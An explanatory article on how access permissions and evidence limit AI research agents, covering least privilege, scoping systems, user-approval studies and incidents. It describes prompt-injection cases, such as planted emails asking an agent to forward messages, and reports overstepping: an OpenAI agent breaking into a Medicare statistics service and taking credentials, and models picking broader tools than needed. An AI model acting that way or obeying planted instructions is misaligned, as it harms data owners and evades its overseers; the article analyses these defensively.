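# Permission and evidence limits for AI agents that search and cite sources

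## What limits an AI agent that searches and cites sources?

A retrieval agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses what to search for and which pages to read, then writes an answer citing what it found. Companies sell such agents under names like "deep research", and people use them for market analysis, legal and scientific questions, and reports on a company's own files. Two things limit what the agent can properly tell its user. First, whoever deploys it decides which sources it may open and sets a budget for opening them. Second, what it has read by the time it stops supports only some claims. Both limits matter when the agent writes its answer, because it still has to write something even if it has run out of searches or cannot open a file.

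### The loop

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for search with its Claude models, describes a simple version of the process. The model decides that a question needs a search and writes a query. Anthropic's software runs the query and returns results, and the model either searches again or answers with citations. In the documentation's example, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model searches for his birth date, gets a Wikipedia page, and gives the date with a link and a short extract.

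Larger agents add steps. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* lists separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) formally describes how such an agent works. The agent splits the task into sub-questions. For each one, it reasons, acts, receives an observation, and adds the action and the observation to its history, repeating this until it meets a stopping criterion. It then merges the partial results into one answer. Research agents increasingly converge on this design, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field.

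An agent's stopping rule strongly affects how thoroughly it researches a question. *MTA-Agent* (2026) describes a search agent for questions about images. Its loop ends when the model reports more than 0.7 confidence that it should stop, when two tool calls in a row fail, when the conversation exceeds its length limit, or after six rounds. Only the first condition relates to the evidence, and it relies on the model's own opinion. The agent can easily give its final answer before it has finished researching the question.

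By contrast, the prompt in *DAGent* (2026), another research-agent design, requires the agent to do more research whenever the evidence for any item is weak, and to "never give up". That is sensible advice for a hard question on the open web, but bad advice when the missing document is one the agent isn't allowed to open, because the agent can then succeed only by getting around the restriction.

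### Why a read needs permission

An AI agent needs security checks on what it reads, as well as on actions such as sending email or changing files. Computer security has long treated unauthorized reading as a violation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it first, ahead of unauthorized changes to data.

Agents make the problem worse because anyone who reads an agent's answer may see material from any document the agent opened. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission to access a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it. Search queries can also leak information. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, by Embrace The Red, describes a test in which ChatGPT's research agent combined details of a live service and its credentials from several issue-tracker tickets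 in a single query, which would reveal the credentials to anyone who received it.

An attacker can also steer an agent by planting instructions in material it will read, which is called prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the agent could then give the user wrong information or leak something private, such as a key to a software account. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an email inbox. The agent needs permission to read it, and strangers can write to it.

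Much of the current work on agents draws on a few older security ideas. One is least privilege, which in Saltzer and Schroeder's words means operating with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent that checks a supplier's contracts, for example, does not need access to the payroll. But Zhou and Zhang observe that the minimum is hard to specify in advance, because an agent chooses its own route to a goal and different routes need different access.

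Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, so a check at login is not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the permission may have changed. For a retrieval agent, the enforcement point is the part of the software, outside the model, that checks each read and allows or refuses it.

A confused deputy is a program that misuses authority it holds for someone else. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident behind the name. A time-sharing company had a compiler with permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did. The compiler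 was acting on authority from two sources and had no way to indicate which one it was using.

The same fault can occur when an agent reads data. Suppose a company gives its agent an account that can open every personnel file, and an employee who isn't allowed to open any of them asks the agent about a colleague's salary. If the system checks only the agent's account, the employee gets the answer. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of this fault, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in a hostile document.

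### The permissions envelope and the budget

The permissions envelope is the set of sources and operations an agent may use for one task, together with its budget for using them. The authorized view is the part of the relevant material that the agent may read. A budget is a hard cap on tool calls, tokens, time or money, while cost is how much of these the agent used.

A developer who uses Anthropic's search tool can set basic limits in a few lines of code, by listing either allowed or blocked web domains and setting a maximum number of searches. The tool rejects a request that includes both lists. If the model calls the tool directly after reaching the maximum, it gets an error code instead of results. Searches cost $10 per thousand, plus token charges. A failed search counts toward the maximum although Anthropic does not charge for it, which shows why budget and cost need separate names.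 An allowed list keeps out sites that nobody considered, while a blocked list lets them through. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default for that reason.

Systems with several agents can set separate limits for each role. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that proposes research ideas, the orchestrating agent can read the other agents' files but cannot search or open papers, and each first-tier sub-agent can request at most 20 paper readings per task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes passing scope and budget together whenever one agent delegates to another. In this design, software outside the agents tracks the limits, which the agents cannot negotiate and which can only be lowered with each delegation.

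"Permissions envelope" has no settled usage. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "effective-authority envelope", *AI-GRACE* (2026) uses "Agent Operating Envelope", and *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses "operational envelope". All three terms describe what an agent may do and under what limits, though the details differ. In the first paper, the envelope holds only standing permissions. A trading agent with permission to place orders of up to $10,000, for example, may still need authorization for a particular order.

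The "delegation envelope" in *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) is a larger departure because it includes a test of evidence. An action with too little evidence falls outside the envelope, as a forbidden action does, and in either case the agent must escalate or abstain. For research work, this merges two problems that need different fixes, since an agent may have full permission but no evidence, or excellent evidence from a file it wasn't permitted to open. The permissions envelope defined above therefore covers only access and spending.

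### Warrant

"Warrant" is an older word, and there is even less agreement about its meaning. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin broke everyday arguments into parts. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) describe these parts in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on his model. In the Shannon example, the claim is that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, and the data are what the Wikipedia page contains. The warrant is the general rule that lets a person infer the claim from the data, something like "Wikipedia biographies usually have birth dates right". Backing is whatever justifies that rule, a qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strongly the rule supports the claim, and a rebuttal names the exceptions, such as a vandalized page.

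Here, warrant has a broader meaning than Toulmin's: the support that the gathered evidence gives to a particular claim. It includes both his data and his general rule, and it comes in degrees. The warrant limit is the strongest claim that the gathered evidence supports. Neither "warrant limit" nor "permissions envelope" is a standard term. Claims can't always be ranked from weak to strong, so the limit is often a set of claims that the agent can make together.

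Philosophers have argued for decades about how much warrant a flat statement needs, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* surveys their answers. Timothy Williamson gives the strictest of the well-known ones, that speakers should assert only what they know. One argument for this rule is that most people think it wrong to tell someone flatly, before the draw, that their lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. Williamson's explanation is that nobody knows it yet. Critics reply that the rule is too strict because it condemns people who speak on good evidence and turn out, through bad luck, to be wrong. Paul Grice asked only that speakers not say "that for which you lack adequate evidence", and Sanford Goldberg lets the standard vary with what the parties need and can expect.

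The weaker, evidence-based rules look more usable for an agent, because knowledge requires truth, and neither the agent nor its operator can check the truth separately from the evidence. But as in the lottery case, if 95 percent of suppliers in a register comply with a rule, that supports "this supplier probably complies" but not "this supplier complies". The standard may also have to rise with the stakes. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* describes Mikkel Gerken's view that acting on a belief can sometimes require more warrant than knowledge does.

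Peter Unger noticed that a speaker who cannot meet the standard often responds to "How do you know?" by falling back on "I think so" or "probably", and that listeners take this as a retreat to a weaker claim. An agent abstains when it asserts no answer, or only a weaker one, because the evidence does not support more. Language models do not abstain reliably. *EARS* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have abstained.

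Recent AI papers use "epistemic warrant" in at least two other ways. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) defines it as the range of circumstances over which a model's recommendation stays supported. Vardi and Sedoc estimate this range by asking the model reworded, narrowed and extended versions of the question, so a model could score well without opening any sources. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) is closer to the sense used here. It defines warrant as a chain from observations to a proposition through accepted rules of inference, and argues that passing a statement through a tool adds no warrant. If a second model confirms a first model's claim without looking at anything new, the claim has no more warrant than before. Romanchuk and Bondar argue from definitions and report no experiments, though this point hardly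 needs experimental support.

### Barred, unread or beside the point

To discuss the two limits together, let D be all the material relevant to a task, A the part of D that the agent may read (its authorized view), and E the part of A that it actually read. Let c be a claim the agent might make. If the enforcement point works, E lies inside A and A lies inside D. Toulmin's D, which stands for data, corresponds to E here.

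Evidence for c can be missing because it is barred (in D but not in A), in which case the agent needs wider access. It can also be unread (in A but not in E), in which case the agent needs more budget. Or the agent may have read a good deal, none of which bears on c, and if nothing else would help, it should make a weaker claim. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) adds that the agent may have the evidence in a form that hides what matters, or that the comparison needed to judge it may not exist yet. In that case the agent has to do more work on E before it asks for anything else.

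Take an invented case. A company asks an agent whether a supplier meets a data-retention standard. The standard requires a written policy of deleting a client's data within 30 days of the end of the contract, actual deletion from the live database within those 30 days, deletion from backups within 90, and a pass in an independent test of the whole process. Ten documents bear on the question, and the agent may read seven:

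- the retention policy
- a list of ended contracts
- the live database's deletion log for January to June
- a security certificate
- the backup deletion log
- the backup vendor's contract
- a staff training record

The agent is not allowed to read the independent test report, the incident register or the supplier's letters to its regulator. It has a limit of four reads and uses them on the first four documents in the list.

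The certificate covers only encryption, so a quarter of the budget has produced nothing useful. The deletion log gives client numbers and deletion dates but not contract end dates, so the agent has to compare it with the contract list. The comparison shows that every deletion took place within 30 days of the contract ending.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Supportable? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy requires deletion within 30 days | Policy (read) | Yes | None needed |
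| The supplier deleted ended clients' data from the live database on time, January to June | Deletion log and contract list (both read) | Yes | None needed |
| The supplier deletes backups within 90 days | Backup log (unread), contract list (read) | No | More budget |
| The supplier passed the independent test | Test report (barred) | No | Wider access |
| The supplier will delete data on time next year | Nothing in D settles it | No | A weaker claim, about January to June |
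| The supplier meets the standard | Policy, contract list, both logs and test report | No | More budget and wider access |

The warrant limit is the first two rows together. The agent can report that the policy and the live-database records fit the standard, and that it has not checked the backups or the independent test. With a budget of seven, it could read everything in A and perhaps add the claim about backups, but it still could not assert that the supplier meets the standard. Warrant for that claim would be exhausted, meaning that no remaining permitted check within the budget could support it. Giving the agent access to all ten documents but keeping the budget at four would not be enough either, because the full claim needs five. Even after those five, the incident register might contain an exception.

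A negative answer can require much less reading. Suppose the backup log showed that the supplier kept a copy for 120 days after a contract ended. An agent that had opened this log instead of the certificate could have said flatly, also after four reads, that the supplier fails the standard. The number of documents an agent has read is therefore a poor guide to what it can claim.

The example is easier than the usual case because all of D is visible. An agent normally sees only its search results, and it may be unable to tell a barred document from one that does not exist. If it searches for incidents, finds none and writes that the supplier has had none, it is making a claim about D based only on E.

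## How is the set of readable sources fixed and enforced?

In the supplier example, the agent could read seven of the ten relevant documents. The user, the user's employer and the documents' owners usually each decide part of what an agent can read, and software then has to apply all of their decisions each time the agent tries to read a document.

### One read request

Suppose an analyst in the purchasing department gave the agent its task, and the agent is about to open the backup deletion log. The system must first authenticate the request by checking who is making it. Surapani and colleagues point out that authentication establishes only identity. A valid login shows that the request came from the analyst's agent, but not that the agent may open this log for this task.

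Zhou and Zhang distinguish four terms that are often confused. Authority is all the resources someone may access and all the effects they may produce. A permission is a single entry in a policy, such as "may read the backup log". A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organization's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or expands the grant. The analyst might have authority over thousands of files and grant the agent a few dozen of them for an afternoon. If the agent needs another file, somebody has to approve it. Having a tool that can open files makes the agent able to read them, but it is not authority, a permission, a grant or an approval.

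Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, describes how to work out a grant. Somebody writes a template once for each kind of task, listing what that task may read. When a task starts, software keeps only the part of the template that also falls within the user's authority and the agent service's own authority, and then applies the rules of whoever owns the documents. Let T be the documents in the template, U those the user may read, and P those that the operator and the owners let this agent read. The authorized view is then

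A = D ∩ T ∩ U ∩ P

where D is all the relevant material, as before. The three documents that the supplier agent couldn't read might each have dropped out at a different point:

| Document | In the template (T)? | Open to the analyst (U)? | Open to the agent (P)? | Who could change this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup deletion log | Yes | Yes | Yes | No change needed |
| Independent test report | Yes | No | Yes | Whoever manages the analyst's access |
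| Incident register | No | Yes | Yes | The template's author |
| Letters to the regulator | Yes | Yes | No | The legal department |

The remedy given earlier for barred evidence was wider access, which in this case requires three different requests to three different people. The analyst could also open the incident register and the letters without the agent.

Next the agent needs a credential. Companies have usually given software long-lived keys with broad access, which suits a payroll system that runs for years. Silverlock proposes a token that names the agent, the user and the task, and that expires when the task ends. The token works only with a secret key, which is held by the harness (the software that carries out the agent's tool calls) and never given to the model, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

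DPoP, a common standard for tying tokens to keys, uses a proof that covers the address and type of a web request but not the query parameters or body, where a document's number often appears. The harness therefore has to finalize the complete request, check it, and send exactly what it checked. Otherwise it could approve a request for the backup log and then send one for the test report.

In this design, the harness and the network both block access to anything that the task's policy does not name. The harness checks which tool the agent is calling and with what arguments, so it can distinguish one document from another. Network controls can usually check only where a connection goes, but they also catch traffic that bypasses the harness. An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not open personnel files", does not enforce the policy, because text that the agent reads later can override it.

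Many developers would have to add the harness check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found controls on which tools an agent has but, by default, no authorization of each call. In such a framework, an agent with a file-reading tool can read every file the tool can reach.

Finally, the enforcement software logs the request, including the user, task, document and outcome. Silverlock's design does not rely on the model's own account, since an attacker who can influence the model's actions can also influence its reports. The software's records also show whether a research agent opened the backup log, was refused access, or never tried, which may be impossible to tell from the finished answer.

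The log can also improve the template. If hundreds of successful runs never used a permission, the template is probably too broad, and if the same refusal keeps coinciding with failed work, it may be too narrow. Silverlock leaves the decision to a person, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine and an unused permission may cover a rare emergency. Changes apply only to later tasks. During a task the envelope can only shrink, for instance when the agent reads a protected document and the software cuts off outside services before releasing the text. (Reads that are harmless alone and harmful together come up in a later section.)

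### Choosing the scope of a task

Handwritten templates work well for a nightly job that reads the same three tables, but less well for a general assistant. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that nobody can foresee every situation such an agent will meet, so fixed rules will be too strict in some and too loose in others. Their system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for each task.

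The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and some trusted context, meaning information an attacker is unlikely to control, such as the user's name, known email addresses and folder names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files. It writes a rule for each operation, along with a reason that a person can read. For a request to answer urgent work emails, one policy let the agent send mail only from the user's address, only to addresses at the company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy also blocked all deletion. Ordinary code then applies the rules, so instructions in a hostile email cannot override them.

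Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks. Averaged over five runs, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that blocked only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that blocked every change. They also planted an email containing a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

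This test is small, and the strict policy scored zero because it forbade changes and every task required one. Many retrieval agents only read, so they would lose nothing under that policy. Their difficulty is choosing what to read, and Conseca's designers acknowledge that it cannot anticipate needs that depend on untrusted data. An agent often learns from one document which document it needs next. If the supplier's contract refers to an annex, a policy written before anyone opened the contract may well leave the annex out.

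MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, starts from the agent's plan instead. It selects permissions that cover the plan, according to Zhou and Zhang, and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. The permissions are OAuth scopes, the named bundles of access that online services offer to other software, such as "read all files". Some scopes contain others. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope uses this ordering and then settles the remaining choices with an integer program, a type of optimization problem. In its simplest form, such a program gives each scope s a cost w_s, and sets x_s to 1 if the agent gets that scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimizes

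Σ w_s x_s

on the condition that at least one chosen scope covers each step of the plan.

There may be more than one smallest scope that satisfies "least privilege". Suppose the backup log falls under both a "supplier records" scope and an "IT logs" scope. Neither contains the other, so the choice depends on the weights someone has assigned to them. *Incomparable Minima* notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its optimum is unique. A plan-based scope also handles the annex poorly, because the agent's plan was incomplete when the agent received the scope.

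*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows the scope to change during the task. It checks every tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes new ones as information arrives. For each proposal, a logic program called an SMT solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once.

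In their example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. Somebody approves this expansion. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the rules narrow automatically so that it can post only to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction misleads the model that writes the rules, permission to send email would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

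Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a similar benchmark. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written Progent rules are prone to error, that hostile tool results might loosen the rules during an update, and that Progent does nothing about attacks on the text of an answer. Requiring approval to loosen the rules addresses the second objection, as long as the approver is careful. The third objection still applies, and it matters for a research agent because its main product is text.

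These designs differ most over what should happen when an agent finds it needs another document. Conseca's policy comes from trusted context alone, so nothing the agent reads can widen it. Progent can widen the scope with approval. Silverlock requires a new task with a new grant. Progent's approach is the most practical of the three for open-ended research, but it relies most on the person approving.

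None of them guarantees that access stays minimal over time. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege for as long as a grant lasts. An agent might need the list of ended contracts for one minute but keep access for an hour, and every read in that hour would pass the per-call check.

### What people approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better by setting permission rules in advance. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

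One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. The remaining 35 set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

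The group with rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 40%, compared with 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved each action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rules group and the AI reviewer group was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

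The main reason is that participants mostly didn't decide in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% for people who had to approve every action. It is unclear why they were so much more lenient, and the comparison is a little unfair because, among people with rules, it includes only those who had chosen "ask". But the pattern holds for reads even when everyone with rules is counted. The assistant read the bank transactions of 17 of the 35 people with rules (49%), compared with 12 of the 34 who approved each action (35%). For private messages, the figures were 54% and 35%.

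"Never" would have stopped both of those reads without blocking any task. Only 10 of the 35 chose it for private information, though they had no way of knowing that it wouldn't block anything they needed. The rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting them was included.

The simulation had no real stakes, and its four broad categories are a crude way to write rules. Yan also recruited some participants directly into the rules group, although randomly assigned participants gave a similar result. With those reservations, the study counts against any design that depends on users to refuse extra access. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. A company can avoid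 some of this problem by deciding in advance what its agents may never read, so users aren't asked.

### Agents that take more access than they need

Even an agent with correctly set permissions can have a choice between a narrow tool and a broad one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a user's calendar, which the agent can answer with a tool that reads only the calendar or one that searches the whole workspace, including emails and files.

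Yang and colleagues built 544 scenarios in which an agent had five turns and six tools, three narrow and three broad, any of which could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. The agent failed if it used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was the small open model Qwen3-8B at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. None of these models is among the newest now. In 99 of the scenarios, the broad tool exposed more data than the task needed, which is the risk closest to a research agent's work. Failure rates in those scenarios ranged from 1.0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

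GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool more often after narrower ones failed. It did so in 5 scenarios before any narrow tool had failed, in 13 after one had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. One model's failure rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%, but another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at the choice of broad tools worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's failure rate to 27.0%.

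A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how much access each tool carries. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) labelled each tool in the same scenarios, for example "administer, cost 9/10", and tested eight models. The labels cut failures by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave the tool's response time had no such effect, so the labels' content mattered.

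On most models, though, labels alone mainly delayed the move to a broad tool until every narrow tool had failed once. The original test doesn't count this as a failure, but it effectively is one, because every narrow tool would have worked on a second try. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least access helped more, in the best case raising the share of tasks that the agent finished without any broad tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. The agent still did not manage this on almost half the tasks, and Parkinson and colleagues describe labels as a complement to enforcement. Keeping the broad tool outside the envelope prevents the agent from choosing it.

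### Filtering search results

An agent usually searches before it knows which document it wants, so the search engine has to remove documents that the agent may not read. The engine can do this before or after ranking documents by relevance, and the choice affects how much evidence the agent finds.

Suppose the search engine takes the 20 most relevant documents from the whole collection and then removes those the agent isn't allowed to read. If a share p of documents is readable, independently of relevance, the agent gets 20p results on average and has a (1 − p)^20 chance of getting none.

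| Share readable | Average results left from 20 | Chance of none | Average number to fetch for 20 readable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | About one in a million | 40 |
| 10% | 2 | 12% | 200 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 67% | 1,000 |

When the agent may read only 10% of the documents, about one search in eight comes back empty even though the collection holds plenty of relevant documents it may read, because those documents are further down the list. An engine that filters first ranks only the readable documents and returns the best 20.

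It is optimistic to assume that a user's access to a document is independent of its relevance to the query. The best documents for a question about salaries are mostly in the personnel department's files, so someone outside the department may be barred from nearly all of the top 20, even if they can read half of the company's documents. The agent may then conclude from an empty list that nothing exists and give up, or it may use its budget to reword a query that was already fine.

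Filtering first has its own problem because permissions change. To filter quickly, the engine usually keeps a copy of each document's permissions in its index, and the copy can be out of date. If the index updates every night and the analyst leaves the purchasing department at ten in the morning, the analyst's agent can still find purchasing documents for the rest of the day. An analyst who joins the department that morning won't find its documents until the next day.

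A sensible arrangement is to do both. The engine filters with its own copy of the permissions, ranks what remains, and then checks each result against the current permissions at the source before any of its text, including titles and extracts, reaches the model. This stops the analyst who has left from seeing the documents. It does not help the analyst who has just joined, because the first filter has already removed documents that the second check would have allowed. Missing that evidence is usually better than leaking restricted documents.

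Text that the agent has already read is harder to deal with. Zhou and Zhang observe that a cached result can outlast access to its source. The same problem arises when several people share an agent. In Silverlock's example, Alice can see revenue data and Bob cannot. If the agent works out an answer for Alice, stores it, and gives it to Bob when he asks the same question, it has leaked the data even though every read was permitted. An operator can keep each person's work separate, or limit the agent to what everyone in the group may read, but both make a shared agent less useful. Attaching permissions to every stored item and checking them again before each answer would be better. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that does this from start to finish.

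### Permission control inside the model

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that checks around the model are not enough, because access control determines what reaches the model but has little influence on how the model uses it. For example, an accountant may need the bill in a patient's file but have no right to see the diagnosis in the same file. A filter that works on whole documents must either pass the file or block it. A model that understood the accountant's permissions could, in principle, read the file and mention only the bill.

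*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains three small models to check permissions before answering. The input includes labels that show what the user may access and what each document or tool requires. The model must first write out which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. The training examples cover cases where the permissions matched, where the user had the wrong ones, and where the user had none.

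The trained models refused nearly all unauthorized requests. Two of them complied with at most 0.27% of attacks. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, was less reliable with users who had no permissions, complying with 6.54% of plain requests and up to 9.12% of attacks. The training could also reduce accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, Mistral-7B answered 57% of permitted questions correctly, compared with 67% after ordinary training on the same material.

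Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, leave the model's training alone and adjust its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a query. They noticed that the same question produces different activations depending on the permissions stated with it, and that these form clusters. The average of each cluster serves as an anchor for that permission. When a query comes in, the system measures how far its activations h are from the user's anchor c_p. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the system replaces h with

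h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ_j (c_j − h)

where the c_j are the anchors for permissions that the user lacks, and α and β set the strength of the adjustment. This pulls the activations toward what the user may see and pushes them away from the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models, using questions from a set of 11,000 about five company departments. Their violation rate, which measures how often restricted terms from other departments appear in answers, fell by up to 86.5%, from 0.036 to 0.005 on Gemma-7B. When attackers pretended to have a different role, 8% to 10% of attempts still succeeded, compared with 28% to 31% when the rules were written into the prompt. But the paper assumes that an attacker can make unlimited attempts. If each attempt independently has an 8.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 58%.

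Checks outside the model can keep a document from reaching it, and a document the model never receives cannot leak into its answer, however clever the attacker's wording. Outside checks are also easier to correct, because someone can find and change the faulty rule, whereas a steered model that leaks 0.5% of the time has no fault as specific to fix. Even control inside the model depends on outside software to identify the user and label each document correctly.

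Neither side's evidence rules out using both, and Sun and colleagues present *PERMIT* as an addition to controls on data. Their method leaked restricted information in 0% to 2.5% of test cases. It could be useful for mixed documents like the patient's file, where the alternative is to let the model use everything. But it is a poor substitute for an ordinary permission check, which can keep a fully barred document away from the model.

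### The Copilot fault

Ordinary checks can also fail because of a bug in the code. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a person's work emails and files. Companies can set a policy that stops it from processing anything labeled "Confidential". On January 21, 2026, customers reported that it was summarizing emails with that label despite the policy.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in advisory CW1226324 of February 3, blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. By February 10 Microsoft was rolling out a fix. The site's author later tested the policy with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny", and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

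The policy was correct and the emails had the right labels, but the check did not work for two of the folders, which is a failure of complete mediation. A model trained to respect labels might have caught some of these emails if the labels had reached it.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is believable, since the users had written the emails themselves. But OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the event as unauthorized processing. Both descriptions can be right, because they concern different permissions. The users were allowed to read the emails (U), but their employers had decided that Copilot was not (P). Microsoft conceded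 the limit on Copilot in the same statement, saying that it was meant to exclude protected content.

An employer can have good reasons for that decision. Someone who opens a confidential email sees the label, but someone who reads a summary of twenty emails may not realize that one of them was confidential, and may paste the summary into a message to a customer. A system that checks only what the user may read has nowhere to record the employer's decision, and the summary would break none of its rules.

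## What may an agent read on the open web?

An employer can list the files that its agent may open. On the open web, millions of owners set their own rules, and many never state them. Most pages load for anyone who requests them, so an agent may be able to load a page that it doesn't have permission to read. Permission depends on four factors, which often conflict.

| Source of permission | Example | If the agent ignores it |
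|---|---|---|
| Technical access | A page requires a password | The read fails, unless the agent finds a way around |
| The owner's stated preferences | A file on the site asks AI crawlers to stay away | Nothing automatic happens, though the owner may start blocking the agent |
| Contract or license | A customer accepted terms that forbid automated reading | The owner can close the account or sue |
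| Law | A statute forbids unauthorized access to computers | The agent's user or developer may face a lawsuit or prosecution |

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics service belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's account of the agent's task. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and expected it to use published statistics.

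The model had difficulty finding the spending figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". It got into the non-public part of the service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. It also read the service's source code, still looking for the figure. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports a similar account from the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said the agent was researching public spending on medicines and tried different techniques to get what it was looking for.

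This experimental model did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so we can't infer from this case how often those products break into systems. But the case shows that a harmless question can lead to a serious breach if the agent treats a missing figure as an obstacle to overcome.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian sites that is harder to classify. The New South Wales crime statistics bureau has a public map that supplies credentials to every visitor's browser. The model made requests through this tool, and the system returned configuration details, job logs and website metadata. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. An agent that can read data with an exposed key may still not have the owner's permission to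 do so.

Agents collected apparently public statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, partly through other companies' browsing and download services. Separate attempts to bypass access controls failed. A list of blocked addresses can miss requests made through a download service, because they go to the service's address and can return a page from a blocked site.

OpenAI discovered all this in mid-August, about two months later, while reviewing old training runs. It has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring.

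### What robots.txt asks

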